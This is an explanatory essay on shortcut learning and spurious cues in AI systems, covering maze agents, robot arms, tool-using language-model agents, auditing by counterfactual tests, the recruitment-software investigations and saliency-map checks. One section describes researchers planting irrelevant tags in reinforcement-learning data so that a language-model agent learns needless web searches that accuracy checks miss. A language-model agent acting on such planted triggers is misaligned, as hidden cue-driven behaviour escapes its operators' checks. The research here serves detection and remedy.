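Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, varied the share of cue-breaking levels from 0.001% to 10% in three maze games. The agent learned the right goal with a share of about 1% in one game but needed about 10% in the other two, so the 2% that worked well in CoinRun is not a general rule.

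Their explanation resembles Pomerleau's point about bridges. Suppose the cheese is in the corner in 990 of 1,000 training levels, and finding it earns a reward of 1. An agent that always goes to the corner averages at least 0.99, and the best possible agent averages 1. If training stops once the agent is within 0.01 of the best, the result can be an agent that ignores the cheese. In general, a policy that always follows the proxy cue can count as good enough when the share of levels where the cue fails is no bigger than the shortfall allowed in training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that this can happen, though not that it must.

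One remedy is to choose training levels by regret, the difference between the reward the agent got and the most it could have got. A second program searches for the levels where regret is highest, and the agent trains on those. For the corner-seeking agent, these are levels with the cheese somewhere else, where it can lose the whole reward. Nobody has to identify the cue beforehand, because the search finds levels where the agent fails by following it.

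In the game with cheese in the corner, all the regret-based methods succeeded when 1% of the levels broke the cue, while random sampling failed. The strongest method worked in all three games at every nonzero share of cue-breaking levels that the researchers tried. But it had an unrealistic advantage because a separate program calculated the best possible score for each level. When the same method had to estimate that score from the agent's past attempts, it did worse than random sampling in the most complicated game. The agent had rarely done well in the cue-breaking levels, so the estimates for those levels were too low.

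### A robot that pulled out books

Unlike a game, which can generate any number of new levels, a robot usually learns from a limited set of human demonstrations. In *CUPID*, Agia, Sinha and colleagues (2025) planted a cue in demonstrations for a robot arm that had to take a particular book off a shelf. The arm was supposed to pull the book out horizontally if it stood alone, but vertically if another book lay on top, so that the upper book did not fall. The researchers gave 120 demonstrations, half using each method, in front of a white or dark background.

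| | White background | Dark background |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Book alone, horizontal pull | 60 | 0 |
| Another book on top, vertical pull | 20 | 40 |

The robot then worked in front of a white background, with small changes to the other books on the shelves, and succeeded in 44% of 25 trials. It often pulled a book out horizontally when another book was on top of it, and the top book fell. This is the same kind of confusion as in the brake-light example.

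The background predicted the demonstrated method in only 100 of the 120 cases, while the book on top predicted it in all of them. A coloured background fills much more of a camera image than one extra book does, so this may be another case of a system learning an easy cue instead of a more reliable one, as in the experiments by Hermann and colleagues.

Agia and colleagues then estimated how much each demonstration contributed to the successes and failures in the trials, removed the half that helped least, and retrained the robot on the rest. Its success rate rose to 84%. Each condition had only 25 trials, so the exact rates are uncertain, but chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large.

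Two other methods of choosing demonstrations did much less well. One trained a classifier to tell failed trials from successful ones, and the classifier apparently used the book on top as its sign of failure, because the failures had that in common. Filtering demonstrations on that basis would remove the examples the robot needed. The other method favoured smooth, predictable movements, so it kept the horizontal pulls and hardly improved the robot's performance.

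The better selection still could not completely separate the background from the method, because the data included no demonstrations of a lone book in front of a dark background and selection could only remove examples. Even if the researchers had kept 20 demonstrations from each of the other three groups, a dark background would always have appeared with a vertical pull. All the trials used the white background, so they do not show whether the retrained robot ignored the background or had only become more likely to pull vertically in front of white.

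### Agents that searched the web for no reason

Language models increasingly work as agents that can call other software, such as a web search or a program that runs Python code. *Spurious Tool Use* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such an agent would learn to choose its tools based on an irrelevant tag. The researchers used reinforcement learning to train a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,000 questions. Half were factual questions, for which a web search helps, and half were maths problems, for which running code helps. The reward depended only on the final answer.

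In each training run, the researchers attached a cue to every question of one type. Three cues suggested searching: a line that looked like an entry in a web index, the word "reference" in brackets, and an instruction to put the final answer between answer tags. Three others, such as the header of a Python notebook, suggested programming. None contained information about whether a question needed a tool.

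After training the agent with the search cues on factual questions, Yang and colleagues gave it maths problems with and without the cue. Some came from DeepMath, the source of the maths problems used in training, and others from GSM8K, a collection of word problems the agent had not trained on. The table shows the agent's search rate.

| Cue | DeepMath, without cue | DeepMath, with cue | GSM8K, without cue | GSM8K, with cue |
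| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Web-index line | 2.7% | 22.6% | 0.9% | 40.1% |
| "Reference" tag | 1.8% | 9.5% | 1.2% | 21.3% |
| Answer-tag instruction | 1.7% | 23.4% | 0.0% | 9.5% |

The problems were identical in both conditions, and an agent trained without cues searched at most 1.8 percentage points more when a cue was present. Training on the planted connection must therefore have caused most of the extra searches.

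The web-index line led to dozens of needless searches for every 100 GSM8K problems, but anyone who checked only the answers could easily have missed this, because accuracy barely changed, from 84.4% without the line to 83.0% with it. The agent could search, disregard the result and still solve the problem. If a company deployed such an agent and another team started adding a reference tag to every customer's question, the agent would become slower and more expensive, but its accuracy might barely change.

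The programming cues had no comparable effect. After training with those cues on maths problems, the agent ran Python on factual questions about as often as agents that had never trained with a cue. Yang and colleagues suggest that an agent has to become good at using a tool before it can learn to associate a cue with that tool. During training, accuracy on the factual questions rose from about 45% to 75%, while accuracy on maths stayed between 45% and 50%.

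The researchers also swapped the cues. Programming cues on factual questions increased needless searches by at most 3.5 points, although the agent had learned to search well. Search cues on maths problems produced no clear increase in needless Python calls. So the meaning of a cue also seems to matter, perhaps because the model had already learned from ordinary text that references are associated with looking things up. The claim about skill is based on only two types of question, which differ in many other ways. Training the agent for longer, until it improved at maths, would be a better test.

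Finally, the researchers weakened the connection by adding the answer-tag instruction to some maths problems too. The instruction raised the search rate on DeepMath by 21.7 points when all the training questions that carried it were factual, by 12.1 points when 90% were, and by 11.7 points when 80% were. The increase disappeared at 70% and was about 1 to 2 points at 60% and 50%. This suggests a threshold between 70% and 80%, but each figure comes from a single training run of 30 steps, so the threshold could be elsewhere. Exceptions in 20% of cases left about half of the effect here, whereas exceptions in only 2% of levels had helped greatly in CoinRun.

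### Comparing the remedies

Randomising the cue is the most direct remedy, and it works well if the developers know what the cue is and can control it, but it does not address other cues. In another of their maze experiments, Langosco and colleagues rewarded an agent for reaching a yellow line, which they placed at random each time so that the agent could not rely on its position. When they then offered the agent a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, it went to the gem in 89% of the cases that counted. The goal in training had always been both yellow and a line, so the agent could not have learned which feature mattered.

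Rebalancing the data requires less knowledge, because Agia and colleagues' method used the outcomes of trials and did not need anyone to identify the background as the problem. But someone has to run trials in which the cue misleads the robot, and the data must already contain some examples that contradict the cue for the method to keep, such as the 20 vertical pulls in front of a white background.

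If those examples are missing, developers have to add some, though they may not need every combination. Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trained a robot arm on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position. When the arm received one task's instruction with the other task's camera position, it often did the wrong task and succeeded only 20% of the time. After they added demonstrations with a third object, filmed from both positions, success on the original mismatched pairs rose to 75%, and the arm stopped choosing its task by camera position. Using software to generate images of each scene from the other camera position was less effective, at 55%.

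Xing and colleagues also give a formula for how strongly a cue and a task are linked when the data come from two separate collections. It assumes that the collections are the same size and have no cues or tasks in common, and that cue and task vary independently within each one. Then

$$\bar{I} = \frac{4}{C + 4}$$

Here Ī is 1 if the cue determines the task and 0 if it gives no information about the task, and C measures the total variety of cues and tasks within the two collections, in bits. If each collection has one camera position and one task, C is 0 and Ī is 1. If each has four equally common camera positions and four equally common tasks, C is 8 and Ī is 1/3. More variety within the collections weakens the link between cue and task but never removes it, because the camera position still shows which collection a scene came from. Ī can reach zero only if the collections overlap, and the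 third object provided some overlap.

Adding variety to the training data can increase a system's reliance on an incidental cue if the variety is correlated with the task. In a simulation, Xing and colleagues increased the number of camera positions from two to ten but gave each task its own position. Success on mismatched pairs of task and position fell to zero, because the extra positions gave the system more ways to identify the task without following the instruction.

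Yang and colleagues instead rewarded the agent's decisions about tool use as well as its answers. A second language model judged whether each tool call was necessary, and the agent lost half a point for each unnecessary one. Needless searches on cued maths problems fell to 0.3% or less, with no loss of accuracy. The judge did not need to be told which feature was the cue. But the published results for this agent cover only maths problems, where it should never search. An agent that had stopped searching would have done just as well, so the remedy also needs a test on questions that require a search.

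Another possibility is to ask a person which goal is right. Armstrong and colleagues describe a method in which a program is given levels with moved coins, but no rewards for them, and produces two goals that both fit the training data. A person chooses between the goals by comparing two pictures. After further training towards the chosen goal, the agent got the coin in 71.70% of levels. The method is proprietary to the company Aligned AI, which makes the result hard for others to check. It also requires examples of the changed world before the agent is used.

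### What an agent must learn to cope with any change

Each of these remedies protects against particular changes. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) proved that an agent that makes good decisions under a wide enough range of changes must have learned a causal model of its environment. A causal model describes which things affect which others, and with what probabilities. An agent can use it to predict what will happen when someone changes one of those things, which it could not do with only a list of correlations.

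The theorem requires the agent to do well after every change of a certain kind. Each change sets or alters one feature of the environment by a fixed rule, regardless of the other features, and changes can also occur at random with any chosen probability. Doing well means that, for every such change σ,

$$\mathbb{E}^{\pi_\sigma}[U] \ge \mathbb{E}^{\pi^{*}_\sigma}[U] - \delta$$

The left side is the average score of the agent's decisions after the change, and the right side is the best possible average minus a small allowance, δ. If δ is zero, the agent's decisions contain enough information to exactly reconstruct the causal model of everything that affects the score. If δ is small but not zero, the reconstruction has errors roughly proportional to δ and may miss weak causal links. Richens and Everitt also proved the converse, that an accurate causal model is enough to make good decisions after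 any such change.

The proof works by finding the point at which a decision changes. If the invented factory cart has its sensors covered, and a needless stop is as bad as a missed hazard, the cart should brake whenever the chance of a hazard is above 50%. Someone tells the cart that they will place an obstacle in a random share m of the scenes. If hazards normally occur in 20% of scenes, the chance of one is now m + 0.2(1 − m), which reaches 50% when m is 37.5%. An observer who sees the cart start braking at 37.5% can calculate the 20% without looking inside the cart.

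Suppose someone tells the cart that lamps will now appear at random. A good controller should stop braking for them. If obstacles appear at random instead, and the staff still mark them with lamps, it should keep braking for lamps. A controller that responds correctly to both changes must contain the information that obstacles lead to lamps, not the reverse.

The theorem assumes that the best decision depends on the state of the environment, and it excludes a few finely balanced cases in which a feature never affects the average score. It also assumes that the agent is told what has changed, but it still covers agents that cope without being told, because their task is harder. A more serious restriction is that the agent's decision must not affect the environment. This holds for a program that classifies photographs, but not for a CoinRun agent or a self-driving car. Richens and Everitt expect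 that the proof can be extended to such cases, but they have not done so.

The hardest condition to meet in practice is that the agent must cope with changes to every relevant feature, in every mixture. An agent that copes with fewer changes may have learned only part of the causal model. Passing a test with moved coins is therefore no evidence that an agent would cope with coins of a different colour. The theorem also does not show how to train a robust agent. If the training data fit several causal models equally well, as when every coin is at the end of the level, no training method can reliably find the right one without further assumptions.

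Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who moves to a ward where all the patients have had a certain treatment. To judge those patients' risks without relearning the job, the doctor must know how the treatment affects diseases and how diseases cause symptoms. A medical AI would need the same knowledge. The follow-up paper *General agents contain world models* (2025) adds that coping with a changed environment takes strictly more knowledge than coping with new tasks in an unchanged one. So a system that can do many different jobs may still fail when someone changes its surroundings.

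### Cues that nobody planted

The experiments show that training can produce these dependences, but they provide little evidence of how common they are in fielded systems. The researchers chose cues that were easy to learn and usually made them perfectly or nearly perfectly reliable. They also knew which feature to change afterwards. Developers of a fielded system often don't know which features to test, and a cue in their data may be weaker or correlated with several others. They also can't infer from the shares of 2%, 10% or 20% how many exceptions their own data would need.

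Xing and colleagues came closest to studying a cue that nobody had planted. They took three robot-control models trained on Open X-Embodiment, a pool of more than a million recorded robot runs from many laboratories, and tested them in simulation. When told to put a spoon on a towel, all three instead made the movements for picking up a Coke can. The training data included both tasks, but in collections from different laboratories. The researchers attribute the error to the collections looking so different that a model can identify one from the picture and choose a task from it without using the instruction. They did not identify which features of the picture the models relied on.

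## Finding the cue from outside: changing the scene and watching the output

Auditors often can't see a deployed model's internal numbers or its training data. But anyone who can control a system's inputs and record its outputs can run counterfactual tests, as Kenny and colleagues did when they removed the traffic cone. Most of the effort goes into deciding what to change and how many trials to run.

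### Choosing what to change

The people who work around a system usually know what accompanies the thing it is supposed to detect. In the invented factory yard, the staff would mention the lamps within minutes. A nurse could explain that doctors order blood cultures when they suspect sepsis, and a dermatologist could explain that ink on the skin is often a marking for surgery. An auditor should ask what is usually nearby when the thing happens, what staff do when they expect it, and which habits or equipment have changed lately.

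The auditor then changes one candidate cue at a time, removing it from scenes where it normally appears and adding it to scenes where it does not. If an assistant walks out to put down a lamp, the car may respond to the assistant, so the assistant should walk out in every trial, with or without a lamp. The trials should also run in random order. Otherwise the trials with a lamp might all fall in the morning, and the auditor could mistake the effect of a low sun for the effect of the lamp.

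### A test with 160 trials

In a hypothetical test on a closed track, an auditor checks whether a driverless car relies on an amber lamp, the suspected cue, when it brakes for a foam block in its lane. The auditor runs 40 trials of each combination of block and lamp, with each either present or absent, and counts how often the car brakes.

| | Lamp | No lamp |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Block in the lane | 38 of 40 (95%) | 6 of 40 (15%) |
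| Clear lane | 35 of 40 (87.5%) | 2 of 40 (5%) |

With a block in the lane, adding the lamp raises the braking rate by 80 percentage points. With the lane clear, it raises the rate by 82.5 points. The average effect of the lamp is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\big[(p_{11}-p_{10})+(p_{01}-p_{00})\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}\,[80 + 82.5] = 81.25$$

or about 81 points. Here p is the braking rate, the first subscript is 1 if there is a block, and the second is 1 if there is a lamp. For the block, the two differences are 7.5 and 10 points, so its average effect is about 9.

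Each average has a 95% margin of error of about 9 points, so the lamp's true effect is probably between 72 and 90 points, while the block's could be anywhere from zero to 18. The test clearly shows that the car depends on the lamp, but leaves some doubt about whether it responds to the block at all.

Suppose the auditor has only past records, in which the lamp and the block always occur together. These records fill only two cells of the table, 38 of 40 and 2 of 40. The difference of 90 percentage points is the combined effect of the lamp and the block. A car that followed only the block could produce the same records, and so could a car that followed only the lamp. Even a million more records of this kind would only measure the combined effect more precisely, without showing how much of it comes from the lamp and how much from the block.

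Real records usually include a few cases where the cue is missing. In the original factory yard, 10 in every 1,000 scenes had a hazard without a lamp, and if a cart missed most of those hazards, we might suspect that it relied on the lamp. But staff might leave hazards unmarked mainly at night, so darkness could also explain the misses. On the track, the auditor can remove the lamp in daylight and check whether the cart still misses the hazard.

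The rates from the test also help to predict how many hazards the car would miss if other people changed the cue. If staff mark 95% of hazards, the car will miss 5% of the marked ones and 85% of the rest, or 9% of all hazards. If they stop using lamps, it will miss 85% of all hazards.

### Cues that matter only together

Changing one thing at a time can give the wrong answer. One controller in the factory yard braked only when a lamp was present and the cart's sensor reported an obstacle. If an auditor adds only an obstacle to an empty yard, the cart never brakes. If the auditor adds only a lamp, it brakes 15% of the time, because the sensor sometimes reports an obstacle that isn't there. With both, it brakes 85% of the time. An auditor who never tried the two together would conclude that the cart hardly responds to anything.

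The lamp's average effect of 50 points would also be misleading here, because the effect is 85 points beside an obstacle and 15 without one. In the 160-trial test, the average was a fair summary because the lamp had almost the same effect with and without the block.

Six cues, each present or absent, have 64 combinations, and each additional cue doubles that number. With eight scenes, an auditor can still test every pair of cues in all four of its combinations, twice each. The first three cues take all eight of their combinations. The fourth is present when exactly one of the first and second is present, the fifth when exactly one of the first and third is, and the sixth when exactly one of the second and third is.

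If a pair of cues reliably causes a failure, it will appear in at least two of the eight scenes. Those scenes contain other cues, so the auditor still has to test the suspected pair separately, as with the lamp and the block. A failure that needs three particular cues might not appear in any of the eight scenes.

### When there are no failures

Suppose engineers retrain the car and it brakes for the unmarked block in 60 trials out of 60. Its failure rate may still be above zero. If the rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest rate that would still give a 5% chance of a perfect result is

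$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

For 60 trials the limit is 5%, so the test can't rule out that the car misses one unmarked hazard in 20. Lowering the limit to one in 1,000 would take about 3,000 trials without a failure. The approximation is less accurate for small numbers of trials.

The trials also have to be independent and resemble real use. Sixty runs past the same block on one afternoon are closer to one trial repeated 60 times than to 60 independent trials. The auditor should repeat the test where the car works, with a safety driver, in different weather and with the obstacles that staff actually leave there. A lamp that has the strongest effect on the car on an empty track might matter less in a busy yard, or some other object there might have the same effect.

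### Job interviews with and without a bookshelf

In 2021, journalists at the Bavarian public broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk (BR) ran counterfactual tests on software sold by Retorio, a company in Munich. The software scored job applicants on five personality traits from their video interviews. BR's *Blackbox Reporting* (2023) describes how the journalists used several hundred clips, changing one factor at a time. An actress gave the same answers in the same style while wearing different outfits. Video producers also edited recordings of a varied group of people.

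Inverse's *A bookshelf in your job screening video makes you more hirable* reports that glasses made the actress score lower for conscientiousness, and a headscarf made her score much lower for neuroticism. A bookshelf or a picture in the background made one man appear much more conscientious and less neurotic than a plain wall did. When BR darkened a video of a Black woman, her agreeableness score fell and her neuroticism score rose. Changes to the sound had little effect.

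The two ways of making clips have different weaknesses. Real glasses look natural, but an actress never gives exactly the same performance twice. An edited background keeps the performance identical but may look artificial. Scores changed in both kinds of test, so neither problem is likely to explain all the results. However, the examples Inverse describes each feature one person, so they show that a background can change a score but not how much it changes scores on average.

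Retorio replied that such factors also count in a normal job interview. That may be true of human interviewers, but BR reports that the developers described the software as analysing voice, speech, gestures and facial expressions, and a bookshelf is none of these. Retorio's co-founder, Christoph Hohenberger, also said the company did not intend the software to be the deciding factor in hiring, according to an article excerpted on downes.ca. Human review could reduce the harm, though a recruiter who looked first at the highest scores would still favour people with bookshelves.

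Drage and Mackereth (2022), in *Does AI Debias Recruitment?*, mention a similar test by MIT Technology Review of a rival product, myInterview. Answering in a different language changed the applicant's personality scores. This is weaker evidence of a proxy cue, because switching languages changes the words and probably the delivery.

In another investigation, BR journalists tested four commercial services that rate how sexually suggestive a picture is. A male reporter stood bare-chested in front of a camera, and two of the services gave him a low score. He then put on a black bra. It covered more of his body, so the scores should have fallen slightly if the services were responding to bare skin, but both now rated the video as very suggestive.

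### Letting a program propose the changes

BR had to think of bookshelves before it could test them. In the Covid-19 study of side markers, a second network suggested changes by altering X-rays until the diagnosis reversed. DeGrave, Cai and colleagues applied this approach to five skin-cancer classifiers in *Dissection of medical AI reasoning processes via physician and generative-AI collaboration* (2023). Two were phone apps, Scanoma and Smart Skin Cancer Detection. The others were DeepDerm, which reproduces a well-known research model; an early version of ModelDerm, a product later approved in Europe; and a smaller imitation of the winner of a 2020 competition.

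For each classifier, the researchers trained a program to make two realistic versions of the same photograph, one that the classifier would call benign and one that it would call malignant. The training discouraged changes that did not affect the classifier's output. Two dermatologists then compared the versions without knowing which classifier was involved or which version it would call malignant. They described the differences in their own words, and after the first 100 pairs they could also choose from a list compiled from their earlier answers.

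For all five classifiers, the most common difference was how dark the lesion was. That is mostly reassuring, because dermatologists also look at pigment. But the skin around the lesion often differed too. In magnified photographs, hair usually went with the benign version. More prominent skin grooves went with the benign version for Scanoma and ModelDerm. A pink tint over the whole picture also mattered, but which version it went with depended on the classifier.

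The researchers tested the tint separately by changing only the colour of 20,260 photographs. DeepDerm scored pinker photographs as more benign and Scanoma scored them as more malignant, as expected from the pairs. The largest effect was a drop of 0.17 in DeepDerm's output, which ranges from 0 to 1. A clinic that changed its lamps or its camera could therefore change the diagnoses without knowing it.

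There was no equally reliable way to edit only the hair or skin grooves, so the evidence about them is less direct. For hair, a clinic could photograph the same lesion before and after shaving, as the Heidelberg researchers photographed moles with and without ink.

A difference within a generated pair can also have more than one possible cause. The malignant version often had darker skin around the lesion, especially for the imitation of the competition winner, which had trained only on light skin. The classifier might be responding to skin colour, poor lighting or both, and DeGrave and colleagues could not tell which. The method would also miss cues that rarely appear in the photographs, such as coloured patches, and cues that dermatologists cannot see or describe.

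The researchers did only part of this audit from outside. They needed the classifiers' files to train the image-making program, and for the phone apps, they extracted these files from the installation packages. Anyone who can submit photographs to a product could still repeat the tint test.

### Testing by subgroup and site

When auditors can't change the input, they can split existing results into groups and look for one where the system does badly. Pomerleau did this with the guardrail images. An overall score can hide such a group even if it is large.

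Jarvis (2026), in *Why it's critical to move beyond overly aggregated machine-learning metrics*, quotes Marzyeh Ghassemi of MIT as saying that the best average model in a new setting "could be the worst model for 6-75 percent of the new data". A model can be best overall and still be worse for three-quarters of patients. Suppose a hospital tests two models on 1,000 patients. Among 750 of them, model A is right for 585 and model B for 600. Among the other 250, A is right for 245 and B for 200. A has the better average because it is right for 830 patients in total and B for 800, but B is more accurate for the larger group.

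In *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations*, Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained between 710 and 4,200 models for each of several datasets, using data from some sources, and tested them on data from a new source. For chest X-rays, they trained the models on four sources and tested them on 71,433 images from a fifth. Models that were more accurate on the original sources were generally more accurate on the new one too, with a correlation of 0.86.

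A program then searched the new data for a subset in which this relationship was reversed. It found 55,000 X-rays, about three-quarters of the total, with a correlation of −0.60. For a collection of drawings and photographs of objects, the largest such subset was about 6% of the new data.

The results are somewhat weaker than Ghassemi's statement suggests. The range of 6 to 75% refers to subsets with a correlation of −0.3 or lower. At −0.3, accuracy on the original sources explains only about 9% of the variation in accuracy on the subset. Models that are more accurate on the original sources tend to be less accurate on the subset, but the most accurate model on the original sources is not necessarily the least accurate on the subset.

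A search through so many images could find a reversal by luck, so Salaudeen and colleagues chose each subset with one group of models and measured the correlation with another. In the X-rays, the reversal was weaker but still present when the two groups used entirely different network designs. Random subsets showed no reversal. Subsets of the images that models most often got wrong had correlations near zero, so the reversal was not simply due to difficult images.

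The X-ray models with better overall performance did worse on patients with an enlarged heart, an enlarged central chest, or a condition of the lining of the lungs. This subset also differed from the full collection in patients' sex, race, and how many had visible medical devices. The models could plausibly have used the devices as a cue, since staff often fit them after a diagnosis, but the study did not test this. An auditor can use a subgroup to decide where to look, but still needs a counterfactual test to find the cause.

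A hospital can apply the basic idea to a single system by comparing its errors by site, scanner, ward and time of day, and above all by whether a suspected cue was present. It needs to know the correct answers for every group and have enough cases in each. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) compared ways of repairing models on data in which most of the rare groups had only two examples for checking the results. The checks considerably overestimated how well the repaired models would do on new data, and sometimes led to the wrong choice of settings.

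Two examples are nearly useless for estimating a model's error rate. A model that guesses between two answers gets both examples right a quarter of the time, so if engineers try 20 versions that all guess, about five will look perfect. Even a single model that gets both examples right could have a true error rate as high as 78%. An auditor who finds a bad result in a small group should collect more examples from that group before drawing a conclusion.

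### Unknown cues, backups and refusals

Even a careful list of possible cues will omit some. Asking people in different jobs helps, and so does searching for subgroups that nobody defined in advance. With images, an auditor can also replace large areas without any theory about what is in them. If a new background changes the output, the auditor replaces half of it, then half of whichever part matters, until the cue is located. Six halvings narrow 64 regions down to one. This method can find a cue in one place, such as a bookshelf, but not a pink tint across the whole image or a cue that depends on two distant parts of it.

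Edits of this kind can change the output just by looking strange. Cropping also seemed to have a side effect in the ink study. An auditor can measure such effects by making an equally large edit that should not matter, such as replacing one plain wall with another. If that changes the output just as much, the system is probably responding to the editing. The most important results are also worth confirming with real objects.

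A backup can hide a dependence. When the backup braked for the cyclist, a test that recorded only braking would have shown a perfect response. The best remedy is to test the planner without the backup, in simulation or on a closed track. If the supplier won't allow this, the next best option is a log of every time the backup intervened. Without either, the auditor's result applies only to the complete car and may no longer hold after someone changes the backup.

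Several developers declined to give DeGrave and colleagues their models, and the developers of ModelDerm withheld the latest version for commercial reasons. Auditors may still be able to test an older public version, as those researchers did, but its cues may differ from those of the current product. Customers can also test a system using the scores they already have, as Kamran and colleagues did with the sepsis alarm.

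Journalists can also use interviews, data protection requests and freedom of information laws. BR learned a good deal about Bavaria's software for booking Covid-19 vaccinations by looking at one couple's database entries with their permission, interviewing people who ran vaccination centres and questioning the health ministry. The software gave older people a priority score equal to their age, while younger people in the top priority group got a random score, for instance between 80 and 90. An 80-year-old woman could therefore wait longer than younger people. People wrote this rule, so documents could reveal it. For a learned system, documents may show the inputs but not which of them matter.

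Buyers have more power before they sign a contract. Helena Mihaljevic, a machine-learning expert interviewed by HTW Berlin, said there were no explicit legal or practical standards for assessing the fairness of recruitment software. A buyer can still make the right to run tests a condition of purchase and ask for notice of updates.

A typical recruitment system now sends a job description and a CV to a language model and gets back a numerical score, according to PyCon DE's *Is my AI Recruiting biased?*. This has made recruitment software easier to test in one respect, because an auditor with the same access can submit thousands of CVs that differ in one detail. The talk presents an open-source program that tests such systems automatically. The same CV may not get the same score twice, so the auditor should submit each version several times. The supplier may also replace the model partway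 through, so the auditor should resubmit some unchanged CVs every day to check whether their scores have shifted.

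## Finding the cue from inside: explanations, concepts and training examples

An auditor who has a model's files can calculate which parts of an input raised its output, and which numbers inside the model carried the effect. If the auditor also has the training data, they can look for the examples that led to a behaviour. Auditors hope these methods will reveal a cue nobody thought to test.

### How an attribution map works

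The simplest attribution map uses gradients. For each pixel, a program calculates how much the output would change if that pixel became very slightly brighter and everything else stayed the same. If S is the output and xᵢ is the brightness of pixel i, the pixel's value on the map is

$$E_i = \frac{\partial S}{\partial x_i}$$

One backward pass through the network gives the values for all the pixels. Another method is to cover one part of the picture at a time, say with a grey square, and record how far the output falls. This takes a separate run for every position of the square, but the result is easier to interpret because each run tests what the network would do if that part were hidden.

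Both methods can miss a simple dependence. Suppose a version of the factory cart has a braking score of 1 if it detects a lamp, a block or both, and 0 otherwise. When both are in view, covering either one alone leaves the score at 1, and so does a slight change in brightness. The map is therefore blank, even though the cart would drive on if someone covered both.

A third method, layer-wise relevance propagation, starts from the output and divides it among the units that produced it, in proportion to their contributions. If a unit has a relevance score of 8 and two earlier units contributed 3 and 1 to it, they get 6 and 2. The method repeats this layer by layer until it reaches the pixels, whose scores add up to the output.

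### The horse photographs

*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) used this third method to compare two image classifiers, a neural network and an older design called a Fisher vector classifier. Both had to recognise 20 kinds of object in a public collection of photographs. The neural network was much better overall, with an average precision of 72% against 60%, but the two were almost equal on horses, at 82% and 80%.

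The maps showed why. For some horse pictures, the neural network's map highlighted the horse and rider, while the older classifier's map highlighted a line of text in the lower left corner that gave the photograph's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had such a tag. Nobody had noticed in almost a decade of using the collection, and the test pictures had the tags too, so the test scores did not reveal the problem.

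The researchers then removed the tag from a horse picture. The older classifier no longer recognised the horse, while the neural network's output hardly changed. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car on a meadow, the older classifier classified the car as a horse.

Reading maps one at a time is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that shrinks the maps to a common size and groups those with similar patterns. It produced four groups for the older classifier's horse pictures. The maps highlighted the horse and rider in one group and hurdles and other riding equipment in another. In the other two groups they highlighted the tag, one for upright pictures and one for wide pictures.

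The grouping also exposed a fault in the neural network that the researchers had missed when they inspected maps for all 20 classes by hand. The network needed square pictures, so the developers had padded each photograph by repeating the pixels at its border. For aeroplanes the padding was usually plain blue sky, and the network had learned to use it. Changing the padding strongly affected the network's output.

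This is good evidence that maps can reveal an unsuspected cue. The tag and the padding were easier to find because they stayed near the edges of the picture, where they made a distinctive pattern. A pink tint over the whole photograph would probably not form a group of its own.

### Maps that barely depend on the model

A saliency map that explains what a network has learned should change when the network loses what it learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018) by replacing trained weights with random numbers, one layer after another. Maps from plain gradients changed. Maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative values on the way back through the network, stayed almost the same even when every weight was random.

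Those maps looked much like the output of an edge detector, an untrained program that outlines shapes. On a tagged horse picture, such a map might outline both the horse and the tag, whichever one the classifier used. After randomisation, maps from two other methods lost their pattern of positive and negative values but still looked like the bird in the photograph, so someone judging by eye could easily have accepted them.

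In a second test, the researchers shuffled the training labels, so that a network could only memorise them. Plain gradient maps again changed substantially, but guided backpropagation still highlighted plausible parts of the picture.

Defenders of the maps replied that the choice of pictures affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used pictures containing two objects, only one of which determined the label. On these pictures, guided backpropagation highlighted the right object, and its maps differed visibly from those of a random network. This is a fair criticism, because a map has little else to highlight in a photograph with one object in the middle. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) found that, of the methods it tested, all those that leave gradients unmodified responded to randomised weights. But passing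 the test shows only that a map depends on the model, not that a person could use the map to find a cue.

### When nobody has mentioned the cue

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues tested that directly in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks to judge bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They added a hospital tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background to the training images for one class. They counted a network as dependent on the cue if adding it switched the network's answer to that class more than 85% of the time, and as sound if this happened less than 10% of the time.

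The similarity score used to compare maps is 1 when they are identical, and anything above 0.75 is high. On tagged hand X-rays, maps from the network that depended on the tag scored 0.65 to 0.81 against an ideal map of the tag, depending on the method. Maps from the sound network, which ignored the tag, still scored 0.46 to 0.61, so they partly highlighted it too. No method reliably revealed the dependence on blur, even to someone looking for it.

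The researchers conclude that the maps gave no warning on X-rays without a tag, but their scores support this less clearly. For three of the four methods, the similarity between the dependent and sound networks' maps was only 0.35 to 0.39, so the maps did differ. However, an auditor normally has one network and no sound copy to compare it with.

The researchers also tested concept activation, which checks whether a network's output rises when its internal numbers move in a direction associated with a named concept. The method detected the tag and the stripes if the researchers included them among the concepts, but the dependent network looked normal if they tested only medical concepts, such as the wrist or a finger joint.

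Finally, 200 people rated how likely they were to recommend a dog-breed classifier, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). About half had trained a machine-learning model. The researchers warned some of them about possible false cues. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation shown | Sound, no warning | Dependent, no warning | Sound, warning | Dependent, warning |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
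| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Attribution map | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept activation | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had the warning and saw the concept results rejected the classifier that depended on the cue. Without a warning, maps and concepts lowered its rating by a point, which suggests that people were somewhat uneasy about it but had not worked out what was wrong.

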